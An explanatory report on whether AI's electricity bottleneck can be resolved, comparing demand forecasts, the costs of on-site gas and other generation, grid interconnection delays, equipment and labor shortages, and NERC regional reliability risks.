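# Will Government Action, Distributed Training and Foreign Investment Resolve AI's Energy Bottlenecks?

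## What the AI power bottleneck is and how to tell whether it has been removed

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialized chips, housed by the tens of thousands in data centers that draw electricity day and night. AI companies now want that electricity faster than power grids can connect them to it, and this shortfall is the AI power bottleneck. Strictly, a bottleneck is a binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits how fast AI can be built, so that more of any other input (chips, money, buildings) would not help. People also use the word loosely for anything about electricity that makes AI slower or more expensive to build.

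AI's demand for power is growing because developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as more computation, or compute, goes into training them. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI, estimates that compute for leading models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Chips have become more efficient, but much more slowly, so training draws more power. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 in a Memphis data center with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts.

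### Power, energy and the path from plant to chip

Power is the rate at which something uses or supplies electricity. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for around a million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Forecasts come in both units, and converting between them is tricky because few facilities run at full power all year. American data centers of every kind used 176 TWh in 2023, an average draw of about 20 GW. But the grid has to be ready to supply their full capacity, the most they could draw at once, which was nearer 40 GW by one estimate that EPRI cites.

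Facility power is what a whole site draws, and IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts facility power at about 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google and Amazon that build the largest data centers, and 1.4 times elsewhere. The other equipment in each server roughly doubles the rated power of the AI chips, so chips rated at 400 MW need about 800 MW of IT power and a site of roughly 1 GW. The largest AI data center in November 2026, the Amazon campus at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 MW of IT power and 1.24 GW of facility power.

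A power plant generates electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across the region, and a substation lowers the voltage before the data center distributes it to the servers. A grid operator, such as PJM in the eastern United States, runs the region's transmission system and power market. A user big enough to need its own grid study is called a large load. Before it can connect to the grid, it must go through interconnection, the process of completing the required studies, upgrades and agreements.

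Any one of these links can fall short while the others have spare capacity. A region may have idle power plants but no line to carry their output to a new campus, or it may have the line but no transformer for the substation. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency's summary of its 2026 report, lists gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips, grid connections and permits as separate bottlenecks. A remedy for one link may therefore do nothing for a particular site. On-site generation (power plants at the data center), for example, avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the developer must then wait for turbines.

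The power available also depends on the time of day and year. Utilities size the grid for peak hours, so some plants and lines are partly unused the rest of the year. A data center with firm service is guaranteed power even at the peak. One with non-firm service accepts curtailment, a temporary cut in its draw when the grid is short of power, so it can use some of that spare capacity.

### Why training needs power in one place

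Training is the computation that produces a model. At each step, the chips process a large batch of data and calculate the gradients, the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters. Developers can divide a batch among several sites, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that the sites must combine their gradients before the parameters change. The next step starts from the new parameters, so no site can run far ahead. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks or months, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips waiting at each step. Short, fast cables inside one campus reduce this waiting, so developers look for hundreds of megawatts at a single site. xAI's Memphis cluster alone drew 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand.

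Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is easier to spread across sites than training because each request is independent and a modest group of chips can handle it. EPRI cites a US Department of Energy report finding that operators could route queries according to conditions on each local grid, with little effect on users who can wait a moment. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI power was split roughly equally among training, research experiments and inference. So only some of AI's demand requires a very large amount of power in one place.

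### Present demand and published forecasts

At the end of 2025, AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI published this figure in January 2026. It counted the chips that five large manufacturers had sold since 2022, multiplied by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other overheads. The figure is an upper limit on actual draw because the calculation counts every chip at full load.

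The 30 GW estimate also assumes that every chip sold is already in service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters between sale and operation. A one-quarter lag would lower the compute in service at the end of 2025 from the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips to 16 million, and a two-quarter lag would lower it to 12 million. The 30 GW would fall proportionally, to 24 or 18 GW. Customs records behind Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, which would be about 22 of the 30 GW.

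Forecasts for the largest single training run start much lower, from about 100 MW in early 2025. EPRI uses a simple relation:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

A longer training run needs less power because it spreads the same computation over more days and so uses fewer chips at once. EPRI assumes that each year compute grows by a factor of 4.2, efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent and runs lengthen by 10 to 20 percent. After allowing for uncertainty in each rate, it estimates that power demand will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, reaching 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

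These projections depend heavily on the assumed length of training runs. Runs have been lengthening by 26 percent a year or more. EPRI expects this growth to slow, because a run of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to a rival that started later with better chips and methods. But developers who cannot lengthen their runs might accept less compute instead of building larger clusters, in which case the low end of the range, which is close to the historical trend, is the better guide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine will need 9 GW in 2030, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 10 GW for frontier training by the end of the decade. The largest power plant in the United States can generate around 7 GW.

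Actual sites have kept up so far. The record for IT power at one data center rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, and Epoch AI finds that it has been doubling every ten months. The largest site in Epoch's pipeline, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. Growth from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW to that level would mean a doubling time of about 17 months, much slower than the trend so far. However, Epoch counts only projects already under construction, and larger ones may still be added.

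For all American AI data centers together, EPRI estimates 5 GW in 2025 and over 50 GW by 2030, half of a world total above 100 GW. It tried several routes to that total:

- Extending the recent growth in installed chips gives 120 GW worldwide.
- An aggressive expansion of chip manufacturing gives 140 GW.
- Capital spending that keeps growing at its 2025 rate of about 40 percent gives 100 GW.
- Capital spending that grows only 5 percent a year gives 60 GW.

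Newer figures are higher. Ostrovsky projects that American AI data centers will reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites a forecast by the research organization RAND of 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The IEA is more conservative and expects the power use of AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030.

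### A projection from compute growth

Growth in chip sales and energy efficiency provides a check on these forecasts. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Power should therefore grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.8, a year. The length of training runs doesn't affect this calculation, because chips move on to other work when a run ends. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, the worldwide total would be 54 GW at the end of 2026, 96 GW at the end of 2027 and about 545 GW at the end of 2030.

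The growth rate of 2.5 times a year describes sales of new chips, while the 30 GW covers all chips sold to date, but this mismatch matters little. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and if sales then grow 2.5 times a year, the stock grows about 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027. The efficiency figure agrees with evidence from individual sites, where Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies an efficiency gain of about 1.4 times a year. However, a broader sample of chips improved in efficiency by only 26 percent a year, and that rate would push the 2030 result above 900 GW.

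| Forecast | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection from compute growth | 96 GW worldwide | 545 GW worldwide |
| RAND, in ITU | 68 GW worldwide | up to 327 GW worldwide |
| EPRI | – | over 100 GW worldwide, over 50 GW in the US |
| Ostrovsky | – | 100 GW in the US |

The projection is higher than every published figure. If only half of its 2027 total were in the United States, that would be 48 GW, roughly what EPRI expected for 2030. Much of the gap comes from the starting point. EPRI started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025, while Epoch later counted 30 GW by the end of that year. At EPRI's growth rate for installed chips, 64 percent a year, 30 GW would grow to about 355 GW in 2030. RAND's figures start from a lower base in 2027 and imply growth of 69 percent a year from then to 2030, compared with 79 percent in the projection. Ostrovsky's 100 GW is hard to reconcile with the same guide's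 statement that data center power needs roughly double every year. The United States had between 15 and 22 GW at the end of 2025, and doubling every year would take it past 100 GW in 2028.

The best reason to doubt the 545 GW projection is its cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion to build and fill with equipment. The projection adds 24 GW during 2026, for about $0.7 trillion, which is in line with AI capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year. In 2030 alone it would add 240 GW, for about $7 trillion. Epoch AI also argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling their own each year only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. If annual additions stayed at their 2027 level of 42 GW, the total at the end of 2030 would be about 220 GW. The 2027 figure looks plausible as a measure of chips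 sold, but the 2030 figure is better read as what demand would be if nothing ran short.

EPRI's forecast also leaves out supply constraints, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether 10 GW training runs are feasible by 2030, even if spread over several sites. Such a forecast shows how much power developers want and is not evidence that they will get it.

### Three meanings of "resolved"

People who call the power problem solved, and people who call it insoluble, are often answering different questions.

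One question is whether power puts a ceiling on AI scaling. In this sense, the bottleneck is resolved if enough electricity can eventually reach AI for compute to grow as far as developers can pay for. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that supplies of power, chips and data would allow, and concluded that compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that power could become a ceiling. The relevant evidence is the supply of turbines, gas, sunlight, power lines and spare capacity.

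The bottleneck can also take the form of delay. A country might have ample power in 2032 and still lack the electricity to run its chips in 2027. Resolving this form of the bottleneck means having electricity when the chips and buildings are ready, and the test is whether finished data centers wait for it. The IEA's warning that physical bottlenecks limit near-term expansion is about delay, as is Ostrovsky's observation that a shortage of grid connection points has driven AI companies to on-site gas. Delays matter more when computing power grows quickly. When it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a fleet running six months behind schedule has only 63 percent of the computing power it would have had on time.

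Another test is how much the price of AI rises if developers get all the power they want, on time, by paying for gas turbines, batteries and private lines. For developers, the added expense may be small. A gigawatt running all year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, near the bottom of the range for average American prices since 2000, costs about $1.3 billion, compared with $30 billion to build and equip the site. Ostrovsky argues from this difference that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. The argument is good on cost but weaker on delay, because paying more does not always get a transformer delivered sooner. Even if the expense to developers is small, neighbors and other people may face higher electricity bills or dirtier air.

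This report considers three remedies. Governments can change the rules for connecting large loads to the grid and for building power plants and transmission lines, which would mainly reduce delays. Developers can use distributed training to spread one run over several data centers, which reduces the power needed at any one site but adds nothing to the total supply. Foreign investors, including sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), can pay for capacity in the United States or host it in their own countries, which helps to the extent that money or location is the constraint, rather than turbines or chips.

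## The case that power will not hold AI back

Some of the analysts who follow data center construction most closely think others exaggerate the power problem. Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than their readers think. Ostrovsky says American energy production will "probably" keep up with data centers. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, lean the same way in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, though they say they have no hard conclusions. The research firm SemiAnalysis and its founder, Dylan Patel (no relation to Dwarkesh), make the most detailed case, which Patel set out in March 2026 in the same podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

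Supporters of this view argue that because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, AI companies can outbid other buyers of power equipment and pay extra to get it sooner. High prices then give manufacturers a reason to make more. And because turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar panels all produce electricity, a shortage of one doesn't have to stop construction. Supporters agree that the grid is slow, but they expect developers to bypass it.

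They also expect chips to run short before power does. Dylan Patel thinks the lasting limit is the machines that print advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 3.5 of these machines, and ASML can't expand its output quickly. Epoch AI thought a hypothetical national AI project could find power for a huge training run easily enough that chips would be the tighter limit for a while.

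### What power costs next to chips

Patel and Dean put power generation at about 7 percent of a data center's cost. For a site costing $30 billion per gigawatt, that is $2.1 billion per gigawatt. Paying double to get the power plant sooner would raise the total to $32.1 billion per gigawatt, an increase of 7 percent, and paying triple would raise it by only 14 percent.

Waiting can easily cost more than that. Chips make up 60 to 70 percent of the site's cost, and Patel and Dean assume the chips lose all their value in three years. On the same $30 billion site, the chips would lose $500 million to $580 million of value every month, whether or not they had power. Paying double for generation is therefore worthwhile if it opens the site about four months earlier. This is why Patel and Dean rank delivery time first, construction cost second and the electricity bill last when choosing an energy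 source. For the same reason, developers prefer gas to new nuclear reactors, which are cheap to run but take many years to build.

Chips may hold their value longer than three years. Dylan Patel reports that AI labs have signed two- to three-year contracts to rent Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, at up to $2.40 an hour. If old chips still rent for that much, a delay postpones some of the income rather than eliminating it, which slightly weakens the case for paying any price to avoid delay.

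At the same rental price, electricity takes 11 percent of the income from an H100. Nvidia rates the chip at 700 watts, or 1.75 kilowatts after the usual factor of 2.5 for overheads. Running it continuously for a year uses about 15,300 kilowatt-hours, which costs $2,300 at 15 cents each, while renting it out brings in about $21,000. Dylan Patel estimates that the owner's costs were about $1.40 an hour, spread over five years, which leaves a dollar of the hourly rent. Even if that figure leaves out electricity, the owner could pay up to 57 cents a kilowatt-hour before losing money.

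Nvidia's newer Rubin chip uses up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as its predecessor, according to S&P Global. With the same overheads, its electricity would cost about $7,600 a year, and the chip would need to rent for about $7.90 an hour to keep electricity at 11 percent of rental revenue. That seems achievable, since Nvidia says the Rubin platform does ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

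Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) uses $10 billion to $12 billion. At that rate, six extra months of operating a 400 MW data center would be worth $2 billion to $2.4 billion. A 400 MW plant of small gas turbines would cost about $0.8 billion.

A company that sells access to its own models may earn far more than a landlord who collects only rent. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that inference can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt per year, with gross margins above 90 percent. A power plant for a gigawatt of IT power costs about $5 billion, so a lab could earn back its price in 20 days. The $100 billion figure should be read as a best case. Six months earlier,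 Dylan Patel had estimated that Anthropic would need about 4 GW to add $60 billion of revenue, or $15 billion per gigawatt, and chips that labs use for research bring in no revenue directly. Even at $15 billion a year, the plant costs four months of revenue, compared with about five or six months of rent for a landlord.

Judging by the $5 billion figure, developers also seem to be paying roughly the doubled price already. A site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.2 GW in total and costs about $36 billion, so the power plant adds about 14 percent to that cost.

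### Building power plants at the data center

Developers who will pay more to get power sooner usually generate it on site. The industry also calls this behind-the-meter power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Some sites have no grid connection, while others run on their own plant until they are connected and then keep the plant as backup. xAI started the trend in Memphis, where it rented truck-mounted turbines and engines and, as Ostrovsky notes, brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of that year.

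The table compares the main types. Most of its costs and delivery times come from Pandey and colleagues, who warned in December 2025 that both were rising in every category.

| Type | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery | Reliability | Largest sites in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines, around 400 MW each | about $1,000 for the turbine alone | longest factory queue, then 24–30 months to build | one failure removes hundreds of megawatts | Google, Wyoming: over 1 GW planned |
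| Small gas turbines, 5–60 MW | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months, then weeks to install | a few spare units cover a failure | xAI, Mississippi: 1.2 GW permitted, part already running |
| Engines, 0.5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | easy to keep spares, but constant servicing | OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas: over 500 engines, about to start in September |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | weeks to install | unproven at gigawatt scale; cells last 5–6 years | Amazon, Ohio: 73 MW; Oracle's Project Jupiter plans 2.45 GW |
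| Solar with batteries | 4–7 kW of panels, plus batteries, per kilowatt of demand | limited by land and labor | 99.2 percent at one small site | Crusoe and Redwood, Nevada: 12 MW of solar |

Large turbines burn gas most efficiently. In a combined-cycle plant, their hot exhaust makes steam to drive a second turbine, and the plant turns more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. But utilities want these turbines too, and each is so big that an off-grid data center might need a second plant in reserve. Many small turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground, which trucks can carry and crews can install in two to four weeks. Gas engines like those in ships and trucks need much less of the exotic alloy that limits turbine production, so more companies can make them. But they need frequent maintenance, with a 2 GW fleet of 5 MW engines requiring almost 40 services a week.

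Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit very little of the pollution that holds up air permits, so developers pay about twice as much for them. At the prices in the table, the fuel cells for Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico with 1.3 GW of IT power, would cost $7 billion to $10 billion.

Solar power needs no pipeline or combustion permit, but panels produce only 15 to 25 percent of their rated output on average. Patel and Dean estimate that installing a gigawatt would take 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers. Fixed panels, which don't turn to follow the sun, might take 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. The Nevada site has run since June 2025 on solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. This is encouraging, but the site is about a hundredth of the size AI developers want.

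Reliable power is harder to provide without a grid. The American grid delivers power 99.93 percent of the time, or all but about six hours a year. To match that, a data center needing 200 MW might install 26 engines of 11 MW or nine turbines of 30 MW, in either case at least a third more capacity than it uses. AI training adds to the difficulty because its power draw fluctuates sharply. At xAI's first Memphis site, the load swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load.

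Buyers have responded by accepting more interruptions. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report in *US Grid Constraints* that many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99 percent uptime and have no backup generators. Backup costs about $1 billion per gigawatt. If it raised uptime from 99 to 99.9 percent, it would save 79 hours a year. Those hours are worth roughly $100 million in rent, so backup would take about ten years to pay for itself, which is a good reason to skip it. However, at $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, the same hours would be worth $900 million, and the generators would pay for themselves in little more than a year. Labs that earned that much from every gigawatt would probably want more reliable power than many of them are buying.

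### Where paying more does not shorten the wait

The argument's weak step is the assumption that willingness to pay leads to faster delivery. Project Jupiter had funding but still faced delays. In November 2025 its developer applied for air permits for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of pollution a year, the threshold for a full federal review. After more than 7,000 public comments, New Mexico's environment secretary agreed to hold a hearing. The developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide. In August the state Supreme Court paused the permit proceeding anyway. The pipeline that was supposed to supply gas from that month still had no approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues expect first gas in April or May 2027.

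Other developers have found faster routes through the rules. xAI put the plant for its second Memphis data center just across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are now challenging that exemption in federal court. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its permit in 26 days for a $900 fee. Both developers saved time through their choice of location or equipment, and offering more money would have done little. A project with a quick permit may still lack equipment, gas or a customer.

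Individual buyers can pay to get a turbine sooner. Turbine makers have sold their production slots until after 2030, but some slots are now being resold. One buyer took over a slot at 16 percent above the fixed price, or 46 percent once all costs were included. Buying a slot this way can cut the wait from five years to a couple. This helps AI as a whole if the seller was a speculator with no site, because the turbine is put to use sooner. If the seller was another AI developer, one data center is delayed so that another can open earlier, and the total number of turbines stays the same.

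The substitutes are also less independent of one another than they look. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found that about 75 percent of the on-site equipment it could identify, or 23 GW, runs on natural gas, so a late pipeline can delay several of the alternatives at once. Every type of plant needs transformers and switchgear, and installing engines takes electricians who are also needed to build the data center. Holbrook and colleagues list six hurdles (financing, permits, fuel, equipment, labor and keeping an isolated system stable) and conclude that no technology currently clears all of them.

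The optimists also worry about labor. From the 5,000 people working on a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, Patel and Dean estimate that 100 GW would take 417,000 workers, while the whole country has 800,000 electricians. Patel and Dean think labor could become the most acute shortage, though they expect high pay to draw in people from other construction work, at least for a few years. SemiAnalysis estimates a shortfall of 288,000 workers in 2027. Assembling mechanical and electrical systems in factories reduces on-site work by about 63 percent, but building those factories also takes workers.

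### How much supply responds to price

Patel and Dean reply that people underrate the elasticity of supply, meaning how much more manufacturers produce when buyers offer a higher price. The three largest turbine makers together invest about $5 billion a year and expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from roughly 100 GW of gas turbines. If AI companies paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of investment at that rate, but add only about 3 percent to the cost of 100 GW of data centers.

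Turbine makers have good reason to hesitate to expand, though. A factory takes decades to pay for itself, and demand can fall long before then. General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001. Demand then collapsed, and by 2017–2022 its output had fallen below 10 GW a year. When Pandey and colleagues reviewed expansion plans in December 2025, its successor GE Vernova was aiming for 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories, and Siemens Energy planned to go from about 20 GW to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030. AI companies could overcome some of this caution by guaranteeing high profits for the first few years. But the money would also have to reach the four Western firms that make most turbine blades. These firms are much smaller than their customers and depend on scarce metals.

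Other manufacturers have responded much more strongly than the large turbine makers. INNIO, which makes gas engines, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. In late 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts from data centers, and by September 2026 it counted 22. Even Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, took a $1.25 billion order for turbines while still testing the design. Ontiveros and colleagues say that getting around the turbine shortage proved "far easier than many had feared." This is the best evidence for the optimists, but it supports the claim that buyers can switch to substitutes more than the claim that high prices quickly produce more of whatever is scarce.

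Binding orders total 75 GW, but Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of 2026. They forecast that this will at least double every year for several years. Doubling each year would give 12 GW at the end of 2028. The subtitle of *US Grid Constraints* raises the possibility of more than 40 GW by then, which would require capacity to grow about 3.7-fold each year.

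SemiAnalysis, which sells its forecasts to companies and investors in this market, predicts that on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Latitude Media reports a lower estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey, passed on by the bank Jefferies, that on-site plants will meet 25 to 33 percent of added demand through 2030. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that data centers would need to get up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid by 2030 to avoid taking a larger share of grid capacity than in 2025. Howden thinks they are unlikely to get that much.

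How much on-site power AI needs also depends on whether chips are the tighter limit. If ASML can't speed up, power suppliers only have to match a fairly slow rise in chip production. But Patel and Dean apply the elasticity argument to chips as well. They calculate that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could cover three years of investment by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, and that AI companies could easily afford more chip factories. If they are right, the number of power plants will have to grow faster too.

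## The case that power will hold AI back

Many people who plan and study power grids expect electricity to limit AI no matter how much developers are willing to pay. In 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. CSIS argues in its paper on "Watt's Law" that power, rather than chips, limits how fast new AI computing can come online.

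CSIS agrees with the optimists that developers care little about the price of electricity and cites the same example, the turbines xAI rented in Memphis, but it draws the opposite conclusion. Developers pay so much for fast power because the grid can't supply it in time, and CSIS thinks this wait, which it calls "speed-to-power", now determines where data centers go. It accepts that markets can eventually fix shortages of lines and equipment, but worries that the United States' rivals are building in the meantime.

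Most of this camp therefore predicts delay more than a permanent ceiling. Robb (2026), the president of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, testified in March that the central problem is matching the pace of change to what a reliable grid needs, not resources or technical ability. A few warnings do concern a ceiling. CSIS notes that ASML, whose machines Dylan Patel considers the lasting limit on AI, told investors in 2024 that energy use could cap training. ASML had a commercial reason to say so, since its newest machines help make more efficient chips.

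### Slow grids and fast data centers

Companies typically ask for power within two years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But the American power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. If a company asks today for power at the end of 2028 and needs a new plant on the grid to supply it, the plant would open at the end of 2031 at the median pace. If AI's demand for power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, as in the projection from chip sales, it would grow almost sixfold during those three extra years.

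Studies take up much of the five-year wait. Before a plant connects, the grid operator models how it would change power flows and identifies which lines and substations need upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives a median of 34 months from the first request to a signed agreement, for agreements signed in 2023. The whole wait for a typical plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centers have a separate queue with a similar backlog. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, CSIS found in 2025 that they could wait up to seven years.

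Equipment also takes years to arrive. In 2025 the large turbine makers were quoting delivery dates past 2028, and CSIS concluded that a gas plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. The wait for a new turbine is now about five years. Transformers are also slow to arrive, as are circuit breakers, which cut off current when something fails. In *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) expect these waits to delay many large electricity users, even though they think NERC is too pessimistic overall.

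New nuclear plants are even further away. John Moura, who directs NERC's reliability assessments, says they are 10 to 15 years away, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Based on CSIS's figures, restarting three closed reactors and upgrading existing ones could add about 5 GW sooner.

New power lines are also being delayed. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) counted 41,000 miles of high-voltage lines under construction or planned for the next ten years, up from 28,275 a year earlier. Nearly all the increase was in planned lines, and the mileage under construction had hardly risen. At least 390 of nearly 900 projects were behind their original schedules, and siting and permits were among the most common reasons. Building lines, substations and power plants also takes electricians whom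 data centers need, which adds to the labor shortage that SemiAnalysis expects.

Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says the electricity industry "got out of practice" during 25 years of little growth. Utilities had spare capacity built in the 1980s and 1990s and didn't need to expand quickly. They also have to make thousands of connected parts work together, which takes study even when money is plentiful.

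### Why one late part can stop a whole project

A data center needs every piece of equipment from the power plant to the chip, so one late part can leave a finished building without grid power. This weakens the optimists' argument that developers can avoid delays by paying more, because paying for faster delivery of a turbine won't get the data center running sooner if the switchgear is still two years away.

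Small risks also add up. If a project depends on five items, each with an independent 85 percent chance of arriving on time, all five will be on time in only 44 percent of cases. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of American data center projects to miss the schedule their owners hope for, and these odds would be enough to produce that result.

One project's delay can spread to others, too. If a grid operator decides that a proposed plant requires a grid upgrade, it assumes the upgrade will exist when it studies the next plant in the queue. If the first developer then withdraws, the operator may have to redo the later studies. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already running when its bill for grid upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after such a restudy.

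More factories would shorten the waits for equipment, but manufacturers can't tell how much of the demand is real. In October 2025, data centers wanting to connect to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, added up to 143.5 GW, while the grid's highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Developers often apply at several sites and build at one, and ERCOT cuts the requested load of new data centers by almost half when it forecasts demand. Real demand is also hard to predict. Growth of 40 percent a year for five years would multiply AI's power use by about 5, while growth of 80 percent would multiply it by 19. A factory sized for 80 percent growth would be mostly idle if growth were 40 percent.

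Turbine makers also remember how orders collapsed after the boom of 2001 to 2005, when American developers built over 220 GW of gas plants. Utilities face the same risk of building for demand that disappears, and they increasingly want data center developers to pay more up front so that other customers don't have to pay for "stranded" equipment if a project fails. Wider use of such payments could make manufacturers more willing to expand, but new factories would still take time to build.

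### Where NERC expects shortages

NERC's latest ten-year forecast, from January, covers the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW over the decade, mostly because of data centers, up from 132 GW in the previous year's forecast. Thirteen of its 23 regions face elevated or high risk within five years, including the five in the table, which are at high risk.

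The reserve margin is the capacity a region expects to have above its peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. It covers breakdowns and unusual weather. NERC also simulates every hour of a year to estimate how many hours a region would be short of power and how much energy its customers would go without. A region is at high risk if it misses its reserve target, runs short for more than 2.4 hours a year, or leaves more than 0.002 percent of its energy demand unmet. The last column divides the unmet demand by the hours of shortage.

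| Region | High risk from | Reserve margin in 2030 (target) | Hours short in 2029 | Average shortage in those hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina | 2029 | 13.9% (26.3%) | 10.0 | 6.8 GW |
| MISO, from Minnesota to Louisiana | winter 2028 | 4.3% (8.5%) | 6.6 | 4.8 GW |
| ERCOT, most of Texas | 2029 | 29.9% (13.8%) | 3.6 | 4.7 GW |
| Northwest | 2029 | 15.7% (15.5%) | 85 | 0.1 GW |
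| Great Basin | 2029 | 15.2% (12.3%) | 310 | 0.6 GW |

The two western figures aren't comparable with the rest because their model doesn't weight results by probability and so produces higher numbers. NERC therefore rates the Great Basin's 2029 risk inconsistently, as high in one place and elevated in another.

PJM has the largest gap. If its peak demand is about 180 GW in 2030, roughly midway along its forecast path to 210 GW in 2035, it will be about 22 GW below its target for spare capacity. Actual shortages would occur in about ten hours of 2029, or 0.1 percent of the year, mostly on winter mornings and evenings when the cold stops some gas plants from running. MISO's summer gap in 2030 is about 5.5 GW.

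NERC puts ERCOT's 2026 reserve margin at 28 percent, counting the grid operator's authority to cut off large customers. Texas gave ERCOT that authority over new large loads in 2025, and NERC credits it with 13.3 GW of possible cuts in 2026 and 53.1 GW in 2030. Without these cuts, the 2026 margin would be about 10 percent, which is below the target. The authority protects households, but it is less reassuring for AI developers because the forecast balances supply and demand partly by cutting off their own sites.

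All these results assume average weather, plants that open on schedule and retirements that go ahead as planned. They use information from July 2025 and leave out most of the power plants that grid operators have since fast-tracked. In MISO, fast-tracked plants could add over 20 GW by summer 2030, almost four times the summer gap. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* also reports that MISO's outlook is improving as planned plants outpace demand. PJM's outlook is harder to improve because its updated plans would add about 16.5 GW of summer capacity by the early 2030s but only 7.5 GW in winter, when the risk is greatest.

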